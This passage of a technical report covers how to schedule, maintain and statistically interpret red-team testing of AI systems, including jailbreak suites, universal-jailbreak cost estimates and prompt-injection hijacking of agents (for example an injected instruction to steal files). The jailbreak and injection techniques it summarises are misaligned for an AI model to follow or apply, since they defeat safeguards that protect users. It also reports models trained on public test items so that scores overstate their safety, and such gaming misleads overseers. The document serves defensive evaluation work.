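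These results seem to conflict with those from OpenBSD, where most flaws were old. Part of the difference is that the OpenBSD study covered security flaws, while only about a fifth of OSS-Fuzz bugs concern security. But the rise from 20% to 92% suggests that whether most flaws are old also depends on how much testing a system has already had. A team that starts seriously attacking its AI system for the first time can expect to find a backlog of old weaknesses. When it later finds fewer, it may have cleared the backlog, but it will still need to test new changes.

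Frequent testing does not guarantee early discovery. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) traced about 8,100 OSS-Fuzz bugs to the changes that had probably caused them. The median bug had existed for 324 days, but once OSS-Fuzz detected a bug, the median time to fix it was only two days. Some of the bugs may have been older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz, which would inflate the 324 days. An earlier study that relied on OSS-Fuzz's own records put the median time to detection at five days, so the result depends heavily on the starting date used. But a fuzzer can run every night for months and still miss a bug if its inputs never reach the faulty code. Similarly, an AI team that replays a fixed suite every night can keep missing flaws that the suite doesn't test.

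PCI DSS leaves companies to judge which changes are significant, and the size of a change may not help them much. Ozment and Schechter found a correlation of 0.53 between the amount of new or altered code in a version of OpenBSD and the number of flaws it introduced, but with only eight versions to compare, the correlation was not statistically significant. Versions 2.4 and 2.8 each changed about 400,000 lines. Within four years, people had reported nine flaws that began in version 2.4 and none that began in 2.8. Version 2.4 added software for encryption and for exchanging keys, which attracts people who look for security flaws. This fits the case for sorting changes to AI systems by what they can affect.

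Testing each change on its own soon becomes impractical. Zhu and Böhme instead test all the changes together and give more effort to code that has changed recently or often. Lee and colleagues point out that so much of the Linux kernel changes that, with this approach, fuzzers spend a lot of effort on harmless edits. A team that updates its classifier weekly could also test the updates together, by attacking the latest version and concentrating on the kinds of request the updates concerned.

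### How much testers' findings overlap

A schedule should also specify who does the next test. Switching to a different team is much more useful than bringing back the same one if their findings would barely overlap, but makes little difference if both would find the same things.

*FIXREVERTER* measures the overlap between fuzzers. Its researchers planted nearly 8,000 likely bugs in ten programs by undoing the kinds of repair that developers commonly make, then ran five fuzzers on them. The fuzzers found 219 different bugs, of which about 42 (19%) were found by only one fuzzer. Together they found less than 3% of the planted bugs, even though at least two fuzzers found most of the 219, so a large overlap can make coverage look better than it is. Some of the planted bugs may have been impossible to trigger, so 3% probably understates how well the fuzzers did.

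Human teams have more varied habits than fuzzers, so their findings may overlap less. But they can also miss the same flaws, especially if they learned from the same published attacks.

An operator can measure the overlap for its own system by hiring two teams to attack the same version at the same time without communicating with each other. Suppose the first team finds *a* weaknesses, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear in both sets. If the second team's findings are a fair sample of all the weaknesses, the first team's chance of finding a given weakness is about *m/b*, and the total number of weaknesses is about *a × b/m*. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping.

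If the first team found 12 weaknesses and the second found 10, with 4 in common, the first team would have found 4 of the second team's 10, a detection probability of about 40%. That would put the total at about 30 weaknesses. The teams together would have found 18, leaving about 12 for a later test or an attacker to find.

This estimate is usually too low because some weaknesses are easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the number still unfound look small. This may have happened with the fuzzers, which found many of the same bugs but missed thousands of planted ones. It is safer to treat the estimated total as a minimum. If the teams have no finds in common, the formula gives no estimate, but that would be a good reason to hire a third team.

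With jailbreaks, the teams also need to agree beforehand on what counts as the same weakness. Two role-play stories that get the same forbidden answer could count as one weakness or two, and the choice could greatly change the estimate. The most useful rule is probably to count them as one if a single fix would stop both.

### Rules and promises for AI

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of models that EU law treats as posing systemic risk. Developers can sign the Code or show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

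The Code's deadlines that resemble a retesting schedule mostly concern documents or general risk assessments. The table shows to what extent each deadline requires a developer to attack its safeguards again.

| Duty | When | New attack on the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Review the safety framework, the document that describes the developer's procedures | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think it is no longer adequate | No |
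| Run light evaluations, which can be automated | At trigger points the developer chooses, such as dates, amounts of training or wider user access | Only if the developer chooses that kind of test |
| Send regulators an updated report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions | Not necessarily, since the developer can reuse earlier work that still applies |
| Complete a full risk assessment | Before release, and before users get a deliberate change that materially undermines the case for the model's safety | Probably, since safeguards must be robust against jailbreaks, but red-teaming is one of several methods the Code lists |

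The Code's measures set no fixed interval for attacking safeguards, but they are more useful on what should trigger a reassessment. A developer must reconsider its case for safety if, for example, it trains the model further, gives it new tools, lets it use more computing power to answer, or learns of a serious incident with a similar model. It must finish the new assessment before any deliberate change of this kind reaches users. PCI DSS, by contrast, requires a test only after a significant change, so a weakness can stay open until the test.

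A developer need not send the six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access are all unchanged, even though attackers can learn new methods in the meantime. Another clause partly addresses this by requiring an update when new developments suggest that an earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. AISI's automated jailbreak technique of February 2026 could count as such a development. The developer would judge this itself, at least at first, and might prefer to conclude that nothing had changed.

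The Code's safety chapter also covers developers of models, not the companies that build products on them, many of which need a testing schedule. For example, it sets no schedule for a shop that connects an assistant to its refund system, although the new connection may create the greatest risk.

AI companies use their own frameworks to decide when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the versions in force that November, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These three versions dated from April to September of that year. Frequent revision shows that a company is paying attention to its policy, but a company can revise its policy without attacking the deployed system again. When a company cites its framework as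 evidence of retesting, a reader should ask for the date of the last attack, the version tested and the effort involved.

Microsoft's guidance for AI agents is closer to a real testing calendar. It calls for testing high-risk agents every quarter and others every six months, as well as after changes. These intervals are also round numbers, but they at least vary with risk.

### What carries over to AI

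The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says AI needs separate guidance because it differs from ordinary software. Its examples include poisoned training data and prompt injection. For retesting, the most important difference is probably how repairs work.

A programmer fixes an ordinary flaw by changing the faulty lines, and the flaw usually stays fixed unless someone restores them. OSS-Fuzz stores the input that caused each failure and reruns it until the failure no longer occurs. Projects can also rerun these inputs after every later change. Because fixes last, the number of old flaws in unchanged code falls, which is the most natural explanation for the decline in OpenBSD.

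A language model has no faulty line of code to correct, but developers can train it to refuse an attack. Later training for another purpose may unintentionally weaken that refusal. Harmless fine-tuning had this effect in experiments by Guo and colleagues, and Franco found Claude Fable 5.1 easier to persuade than Fable 5. Neither study followed a particular repaired weakness until it reopened, so they do not show how often repairs fail. They do show that resistance can disappear as a side effect, which would be unusual for a patched line of code.

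A run of good results is a weaker reason to wait longer between tests for AI than for ordinary software. The owner of a stable program might reasonably wait longer after several tests with few findings. An AI operator could do something similar if every part of the system stayed the same and attack methods had not advanced much. Once the developer retrains the model, the earlier results are much weaker evidence about its security.

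The quiet period is a poor guide for AI systems. An attacker may need weeks to understand a new operating system, but a chatbot accepts ordinary language, and attacks often transfer between models. FAR.AI broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro within minutes, and AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards within hours. Both groups were professionals, so we can't tell from these times when criminals would succeed, but the speed makes it unwise to count on 110 quiet days. An agent inside a company's own network may take longer to attack, because the attacker first has to learn which tools it has and what data it reads.

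The link between changes and new weaknesses is the finding that applies best to AI systems. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour on almost any subject at once, whereas most of OpenBSD's code was unchanged after seven and a half years. The share of weaknesses that come from changes is unlikely to match Zhu and Böhme's 77%, which they got by tracing bugs to individual code changes. People usually can't trace a jailbreak to one step in a model's training.

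The longest deadlines are the least suited to AI systems. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released a new flagship model about every two and a half months. At that rate, a bank that upgraded its assistant each time would use about 14 new models between three-yearly threat-led tests, and about five between annual tests. DORA's rule on larger changes should make the bank test sooner, but only if the bank counts a new model as a larger change. If it treats the model as a routine supplier update, it could meet every scheduled deadline and still never test most of the models its customers use.

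An annual test is therefore a reasonable minimum for an AI system, but a poor main schedule. If change triggers work well, scheduled tests have to cover what they miss, such as a provider's unannounced update or slow progress by attackers. Scheduled tests also give testers another chance to find weaknesses that were there all along. The OpenBSD record suggests that such weaknesses can survive many ordinary checks, so the operator may gain more from giving the annual test to a new team with extra time than from having the usual team repeat it a few months early.

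## Keeping a fixed attack suite useful

A fixed suite is usually the only attack test cheap enough to run on every release. But if nobody maintains it, scores tend to improve whether or not the system has become safer.

### What a fixed suite can and cannot show

A fixed suite is most valuable for catching regressions. If a stored attack failed against last week's version and works against this week's, the update probably weakened the system, and the team can learn this within hours. If the attack fails again, the team has evidence that the system still resists that particular attack. Because a model's answers vary, several failed tries are better evidence than one.

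A suite also makes comparisons fairer, because every version gets the same prompts. An adaptive attacker writes different prompts for each version. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) warn in *Jailbreak Distillation* that small changes to such an attack's set-up can greatly alter its success rate. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, archives the exact text of its attacks for this reason, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

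The comparison is more informative if the suite also sends each attack's underlying request in plain form. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight systems, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and they call this 7.57-point difference the resilience gap. An operator can run the same pairs after an update. If unsafe answers rise for both versions, the model has become more compliant in general, but if they rise only for the jailbreak versions, the update has weakened its resistance to jailbreaks.

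But a suite can't find a weakness that none of its items covers, and some defences have passed static tests and then failed against attackers who adapt.

### FAR.AI's minimum for every model

FAR.AI's leaderboard is a good example of a large fixed suite. It measures models against the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published in July 2026. The standard sets out common attacks that any leading model should be able to withstand with only the defences that other developers already have in production.

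Timm and colleagues started with 67 known techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, and 21 are additions to it, such as a false claim of authority. Another 17 transform the text, for example by encoding it, and the remaining 6 are follow-up messages. Each attack combines one core strategy with any number of additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. They built their 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations this way.

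The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half were technical requests that did not state a purpose, and half were openly harmful. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. Within a domain, an attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then half of 24 others, and finally 75% of all 72. The first stage saves a lot of money with little risk of rejecting a good attack. If all requests were equally hard, an attack that worked 75% of the time would fail that stage only about 3% of the time.

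The scoring is a bigger source of error. Automated judges checked whether each answer complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful content. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, they wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, even an attack that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. They can't have been, because Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, the miss rate makes the lack of universal biology jailbreaks for the four newest models weaker evidence of their safety than it appears.

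FAR.AI also estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. The attacker tries attacks from the pool in random order, testing each on 8 requests and continuing to 103 in total if it works on at least half of the 8. If each attempt costs 5 cents, one attack in ten passes the first check, and one in 50 is universal, the attacker would make an average of 17.5 attempts per attack, at about 88 cents, and spend about $44 on 50 attacks. Timm and colleagues raise the estimate when the successful attacks resemble each other, because an attacker is less likely to come across one of ten versions of the same trick by chance than one of ten different tricks.

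| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

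The headline costs, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, this simpler method gives $24 and the more careful one gives $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. The figures are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay, and an operator should compare only figures from the same formula.

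"Over $14,200" means that the researchers found no universal jailbreak and are 95% confident that finding one with their toolkit, if one exists, would cost at least that much. Under their formula, doubling the number of failed attacks would roughly double this bound, even though the model would be no safer.

FAR.AI therefore treats a failure as much more informative than a pass. A model that fails is open to attacks that its competitors already stop. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls a pass "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The tests left out adaptive attacks, agents with tools, and harms outside the five domains.

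The suite will also become less useful over time. FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could improve their defences. This was responsible, but it means later models may resist these attacks better than they resist others.

### How a suite wears out

In software testing, this problem is called the pesticide paradox. Boris Beizer described it in the second edition of *Software Testing Techniques* (1990), in a passage reproduced in *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out* (textarcana, 2011). Every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler ones that it can't find, much as a pesticide leaves the insects that resist it. Beizer argued that test suites wear out because programmers learn from the bugs they are shown and make fewer of the same kind, which happens faster when the feedback is better.

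Beizer described test suites that became less useful because programming improved. An AI attack suite can become less useful with much less real improvement, because developers can train a model directly on the test items.

The easiest problem to notice is a score stuck at its lowest or highest value. In Franco's tests, fixed disguises almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, even though adaptive attacks did. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), an updated version of a 2024 safety benchmark, gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 perfect scores on both its old and its new prompts. Filters in front of the two models had blocked every prompt, so the scores didn't measure the models themselves. If an update weakened one of the models, its score would stay perfect for as long as the filter held.

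Another cause is that developers build defences around published attacks. Typically, a stored attack then fails but a light rewording of it works. A stranger symptom is that a system seems safer under attack than without one. Three of the five larger systems that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. These systems may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever its content, but they may also have misunderstood the disguised requests, or the judges may have made mistakes. A tester can check by putting a harmless request, such as a request for a soup recipe, inside the same jailbreak. If the system refuses that too, it is probably reacting to the disguise.

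Attacks written for old models may also stop working on new ones for reasons unrelated to safety. When this happens, their success rates usually fall with each generation while new attacks on the same requests still succeed, as in Mitra's Gemma 3 results. Conversely, *JailMeter* found that small models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks because they could not follow the instructions. A more capable successor might follow them, so a low success rate on the old model would be a poor guide to the new one.

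When a system gains a new tool, or a new kind of harm becomes possible, the score can stay excellent because no item covers the addition. After a search of recent regulations and policies, AIR-BENCH Live added 21 categories of harm to the original 314, including theft of a model's weights and autonomous cyberattacks. Tools can also require a different way of scoring. *MobileJailBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, counts an attack as successful if it causes a forbidden change on the device. A suite that scored only the agent's written answer could miss a payment the agent had made. The best protection is to list the system's tools and the harms that matter, then look for any that have no test item.

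Scoring rules also become outdated. Researchers once counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer began by agreeing to help. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains that OpenAI has since trained models to give a helpful-sounding answer that leaves out the dangerous part. The old rule would count many of these safe answers as successful jailbreaks. Human reviewers should therefore read a sample of answers from each new model and compare their verdicts with the automated judge's.

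### When only the suite has changed

Suppose a company runs 200 stored attacks on its assistant in January, and 40 succeed. In July it runs them on a new version, and only 10 succeed, a drop from 20% to 5%. Before announcing this apparent improvement, the team rewords each attack, keeping the harmful request and the underlying trick, and runs the reworded attacks on both versions of the assistant.

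| Version | Old wordings | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| January | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| July | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The new version is no better at resisting these tricks. Its developer had trained it on the old wordings, which were public, and it had learned to resist little beyond them.

The comparison depends on testing the January version too. If the new wordings had succeeded 50% of the time against it, they would have been stronger attacks, and 20% in July would have been a real improvement. The team should also avoid developing the new wordings against the July version alone, because attacks tailored to one model often transfer badly to others, which would make the January version look safer than it was.

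Real results are rarely this clear. With the same judge and only English prompts, AIR-BENCH Live scored DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.69 on the old prompts and 0.49 on the new ones, where 1 means the model always refused. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62. The same models therefore looked safer on the old prompts. The ageing of those prompts may be part of the reason, since GPT-4o, which also dates from 2024, lost only 0.02. But the much newer Grok 4.3 also lost only 0.02, and the new prompts might have been harder from the start.

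GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's stored cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which again could reflect better security, the suite's age or both. OpenAI's new test rounds with its latest attackers are better evidence of how Astra handles current attacks.

### Generating fresh items automatically

Writing new attacks by hand is slow, so researchers have automated much of the work. Zhang and colleagues used four existing attack programs to turn 200 harmful requests into a large pool of prompts. They tested these on four small open models and kept the 500 prompts that worked on the most models. On ten other models, the 500 prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for the widely used HarmBench suite.

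Careful selection accounted for much of the gain, since 500 prompts drawn at random from the same pool succeeded only 53.1% of the time. But the strongest set clearly distinguished only 71.1% of the pairs of models, compared with HarmBench's 75.6%, because most of its prompts broke most models. A set made up of the best prompts for each harmful request had a lower average success rate, 73.3%, but distinguished 84.4% of the pairs, so an operator comparing versions would probably prefer it. The models tested are now old, so today's success rates could be very different, and Zhang and colleagues stress that their method does not replace red-teaming.

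Other methods update an existing suite instead of building a new one. *ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify what each item tests and write variations that test the same thing. A second model checks the variations, and the system keeps those that several target models do badly on, since an item tuned to one model's quirks would make comparisons unfair. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), which covers models that process images, replaces only the worst 20% or 50% of a benchmark's items.

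Automation can also bring in new kinds of attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns research papers into runnable attacks and reduces the code needed for each one by 58%. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) monitor the live traffic behind a safety filter for unfamiliar jailbreaks and types of harm. They have released nine test sets for six new threats. Live traffic is especially useful to an operator because it shows what people are trying on that system. Its main limitation is that it misses attackers nobody has noticed.

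The main risk is that automated methods repeat their own blind spots. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, warn that if the model writing a test shares biases with the model being tested, the test items may drift towards a narrow set of weaknesses. AIR-BENCH Live used closely related OpenAI models to write, criticise and judge its English prompts. Using several unrelated models, or having a person check a sample of the items, would reduce the risk.

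### A maintenance procedure

Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. They suggest keeping some tasks fixed so that results can be compared over time, and adding a live set of current ones. An operator can do the same with attacks, and should also keep some of them private.

| Part of the suite | Contents | When it changes | Main use |
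|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen core | Plain harmful requests and known jailbreaks for each main harm | Only when the team issues a new numbered edition | Comparing versions over a long period |
| Rotating part | Recent findings and fresh wordings | Every quarter, and after an important new attack | Testing against current known attacks |
| Held-out part | Similar attacks that the system's developers have not seen | Whenever an item leaks or developers need it for a repair | Checking whether good scores come from familiarity with the items |

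Public benchmarks already keep some items private. Maple and colleagues do not publish their attacks, partly to keep developers from fitting models to them. Scale Labs includes private prompts in its FORTRESS leaderboard for a similar reason. If a system resists the public items much better than equally difficult private ones, its developers have probably trained it on the public items or on something close to them. Prompts are hard to keep private when another company runs the model, because each test shows them to that company. The operator should get the provider to promise not to train on the prompts, and should replace them regularly in any case.

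Timm and colleagues recommend turning each new jailbreak into a reusable template. A single stored text would soon stop being a useful test, so the team should add the exact text that worked, several rewordings of it, the harmful request without its disguise, and a harmless request in the same disguise. One or two rewordings should go into the held-out part of the suite. Each entry also needs a date, the version it worked on, the tools it requires and a definition of a successful attack. For example, if a hotel's booking agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a guest review, the new items might hide similar instructions in an email and a menu, and an attack would succeed if the agent changed a booking.

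**Retiring an item.** An operator who retires attacks because they don't distinguish between versions of a system could discard the most important ones, since an attack that works on every version is a weakness that someone needs to fix. Favouring items that distinguish between models makes sense for a public ranking, and some automated methods do this. *SSP-Bench* (2026) uses this measure to guide the generation of new items, and *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives less weight to benchmarks that no longer distinguish between the top models.

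If an attack always fails, the team should try rewording it. If a new wording works, it should replace the old one in the rotating part of the suite. If several rewordings fail on several versions of the system, the team can drop the attack from the headline score but should keep it in an archive that is run on every release, in case later training reopens the weakness.

**Changing the suite.** Before switching to a new edition of the suite, the team should run both editions on the current version of the model and at least one earlier version, while the provider still offers the earlier one. Saving every answer also lets the team rescore old answers without the old model if only the scoring rule changes.

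A quarterly review is a reasonable start, though LiveBench, a benchmark of general abilities, adds new problems every month. Replacing a fifth of the rotating part each quarter would renew it completely in 15 months. Without a schedule, a suite can stay in use long after it stops being informative. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years.

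### Comparing results after the suite changes

If a team changes its attack suite, drops the old items and reports one combined score, it cannot compare this year's result with last year's. A lower attack success rate could mean that the system improved or that the new attacks were weaker.

Running the old and new editions side by side largely solves the problem. Suppose attacks in the first edition succeed 20% of the time against version A and 15% against version B, while those in a harder second edition succeed 30% of the time against version B and 24% against version C. The rate fell by a quarter from A to B and by a fifth from B to C, so the combined drop from A to C is about 40%. Comparing A's 20% directly with C's 24% would wrongly suggest that the system had become less safe. Economists link price indexes in a similar way when the basket changes.

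The 40% is an estimate because it assumes that B's improvement on the first edition would also have appeared on the second. If B had learned only the first edition's wordings, the calculation would overstate its progress. Running the second edition on version A as well would show whether this assumption holds.

Some evidence also suggests that replacing every item can leave comparisons mostly intact. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark without reusing any of its prompts and ranked the same ten models again. The rank correlation was 0.822, meaning the order changed for 4 of the 45 pairs of models. This is encouraging for public rankings, but an operator usually compares two consecutive versions of one system, which may differ much less than most of those pairs. Running both the old and new suites on both versions is therefore safer than relying on the rankings to stay the same.

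Keeping every item unchanged does not guarantee a fair comparison either, because scores from before and after a developer trains on the items don't mean the same thing, as the January and July versions of the assistant show. The frozen core's results are most informative when reported beside those from the rotating and held-out parts. If the core's attack success rate falls while the other two stay level, the team should suspect that the core has aged and write new wordings before reporting an improvement.

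## Telling a real change from chance

Suppose 4 of 200 stored attacks succeed against one version of an assistant and 8 of 200 against the next. The attack success rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but the difference may be due to chance. If the true rate were 3% for both versions, a gap at least that large would appear in about three out of ten comparisons. A language model's answers vary from one try to the next, and *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, notes that two scores for the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

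Before ordering a repair or announcing an improvement, a team needs to know how large a change must be for its test to detect it and whether the two scores it is comparing measure the same thing.

### One attempt or many

An attack success rate can mean the chance that a single attempt succeeds or the chance that at least one of several attempts does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 2%, an attacker with 25 attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, so two accurate reports on the same system could give rates of 2% and 40%.

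Published comparisons sometimes mistake extra tries for a stronger attack, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but it allowed its own attack 392 answers per request and the rival only one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a success rate of 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised jailbreaks scored 88% on that model with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

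The formula is inaccurate when some targets are easier than others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes prompt-injection tests that CAISI, a centre within NIST, ran on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The injected instructions covered five tasks, from sending an innocuous email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would have succeeded almost 100% of the time.

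The shortfall suggests that some targets were nearly immune while others were easy to break. Repeated attempts add little at either extreme, so the average rises mostly because of the targets in between. The same thing can happen when the average success rate is low. If every request has a 2% chance of being broken on each attempt, 25 attempts break 40% of the requests. If one request in ten has a 20% chance and the rest are immune, the average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but 25 attempts break only 10% of the requests.

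A single average also hides which tasks are easy for an attacker. In CAISI's tests, getting the agent to run a malicious script was both likely to work and very damaging, so a team should report each task separately.

Testers can estimate the effect of many attempts without making them all. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve to how the chance of success varies across requests. With 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request separately gave an error of 12 points, largely because it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that will never succeed.

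They also found that, of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. The ranking of two versions of a system could reverse in the same way, so the team should choose the number of attempts to match the threat. An anonymous user of a public chatbot can try hundreds of times, while someone who plants an instruction in a document that an agent reads once may get only one attempt.

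### How many attempts a comparison needs

The number of attempts depends mainly on the size of the change the team wants to detect. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and detect a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. For independent attempts, the formula in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) then reduces to

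*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new success rates and *n* is the number of attempts on each version. For a rise from 2% to 4%, this gives about 1,140.

| Old rate | New rate | Attempts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 135 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |

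With 200 attempts per version, a team would detect a doubling from 2% to 4% only about one time in five, so a result of "no significant change" from such a test is very weak evidence that the system is as safe as before. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calculated that a set of 35 harmful requests could detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points. One model refused 87% of these requests before harmless fine-tuning and 79% afterwards, a drop that could have been due to chance.

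For security, missing a new weakness is usually worse than a false alarm. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the number of attempts needed for the 2% to 4% comparison from 1,140 to about 1,520. False alarms still matter if tests are frequent. A team that tests a classifier every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. It can rerun a suspicious comparison with fresh attempts before starting a repair.

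A system may also be vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so if all 300 fail, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

This limit applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's performance on a particular set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are less certain, so two models can differ clearly on the test questions but not on that population. The attacks in a test suite are also not a random sample of everything attackers will try, so no formula can extend the 1% limit to techniques invented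 after the test.

### Running the same attacks on both versions

A comparison is more precise if the team runs the same attacks on both versions and compares the results attack by attack. This removes much of the noise that comes from some attacks being stronger than others.

Suppose a team runs 400 attacks on each version, and 8 succeed against the old one and 16 against the new one. These totals could come from very different results:

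| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on both versions | 8 | 0 |
| Worked only on the old version | 0 | 8 |
| Worked only on the new version | 8 | 16 |
| Chance of a split this uneven if nothing changed | 0.8% | 15% |

If the system had not changed, an attack whose result differed between runs would be equally likely to differ in either direction. Eight changes in the same direction are strong evidence of a regression, but a split of 16 to 8 could easily be luck. Both change the total by eight, so a team that kept only the totals could not tell them apart. When the old successes nearly all persist, as in the first case, running about 385 attacks on both versions can be as informative as 1,140 independent attempts on each.

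Related attacks give less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a team makes 1,140 attempts by writing ten wordings of each of 114 tricks. If one wording of a trick fails, the others will probably fail too. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same trick, the 1,140 attempts are worth only about 207 independent ones. Miller found a similar effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage. The correct margin of error was three times the usual estimate, so about 9,600 questions were worth roughly 1,000 independent ones. Related attempts also weaken a clean result. If 300 attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1% to nearly 10% when the attempts are ten wordings each of 30 tricks and all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together.

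Repeating the same attack also has limited value. In Miller's example, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. No number of repeats could reduce it by more than two thirds, so money for extra testing is soon better spent on new attacks. Miller advises against reducing the model's randomness to get steadier scores, since this changes the behaviour under test.

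A useful check is to test the old version twice and compare the two scores. Kaplan did this with 40 model set-ups, using 180 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed. Two scores for the same set-up typically differed by about 3 points. The unmodified model's scores also varied by up to 3 points between servers, which is a good reason to test the old and new versions side by side instead of comparing the new version with a score from months ago.

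The settings have to match too, because a model's reasoning can hide a large change. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to the same questions about resources and influence were about as good as those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. This was a small model that Kaplan had deliberately damaged, but operators do shorten or disable reasoning to save money. If users can reach the system in both modes, the team should test both.

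### Errors in the scoring

A consistent automated judge adds little random noise. In Kaplan's comparisons, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, because making the same mistake every time adds no noise.

False alarms by the judge are especially harmful when real successes are rare. FAR.AI's judges had a 2.3% false-alarm rate and a 23.6% miss rate. At those rates, a true success rate of 2% would be measured as 3.8%, and a true rate of 4% as 5.3%. The measured rate would rise by only about two fifths even though the true rate doubled, and detecting the change would take about 3,100 attempts per version instead of 1,140.

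The problem gets worse with repeated attempts, because every answer gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge had an independent 2.3% chance of wrongly flagging each answer, a perfectly safe system would appear to fail on 44% of requests after 25 attempts at each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in practice. In one comparison, an attack that tries many variations of each request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

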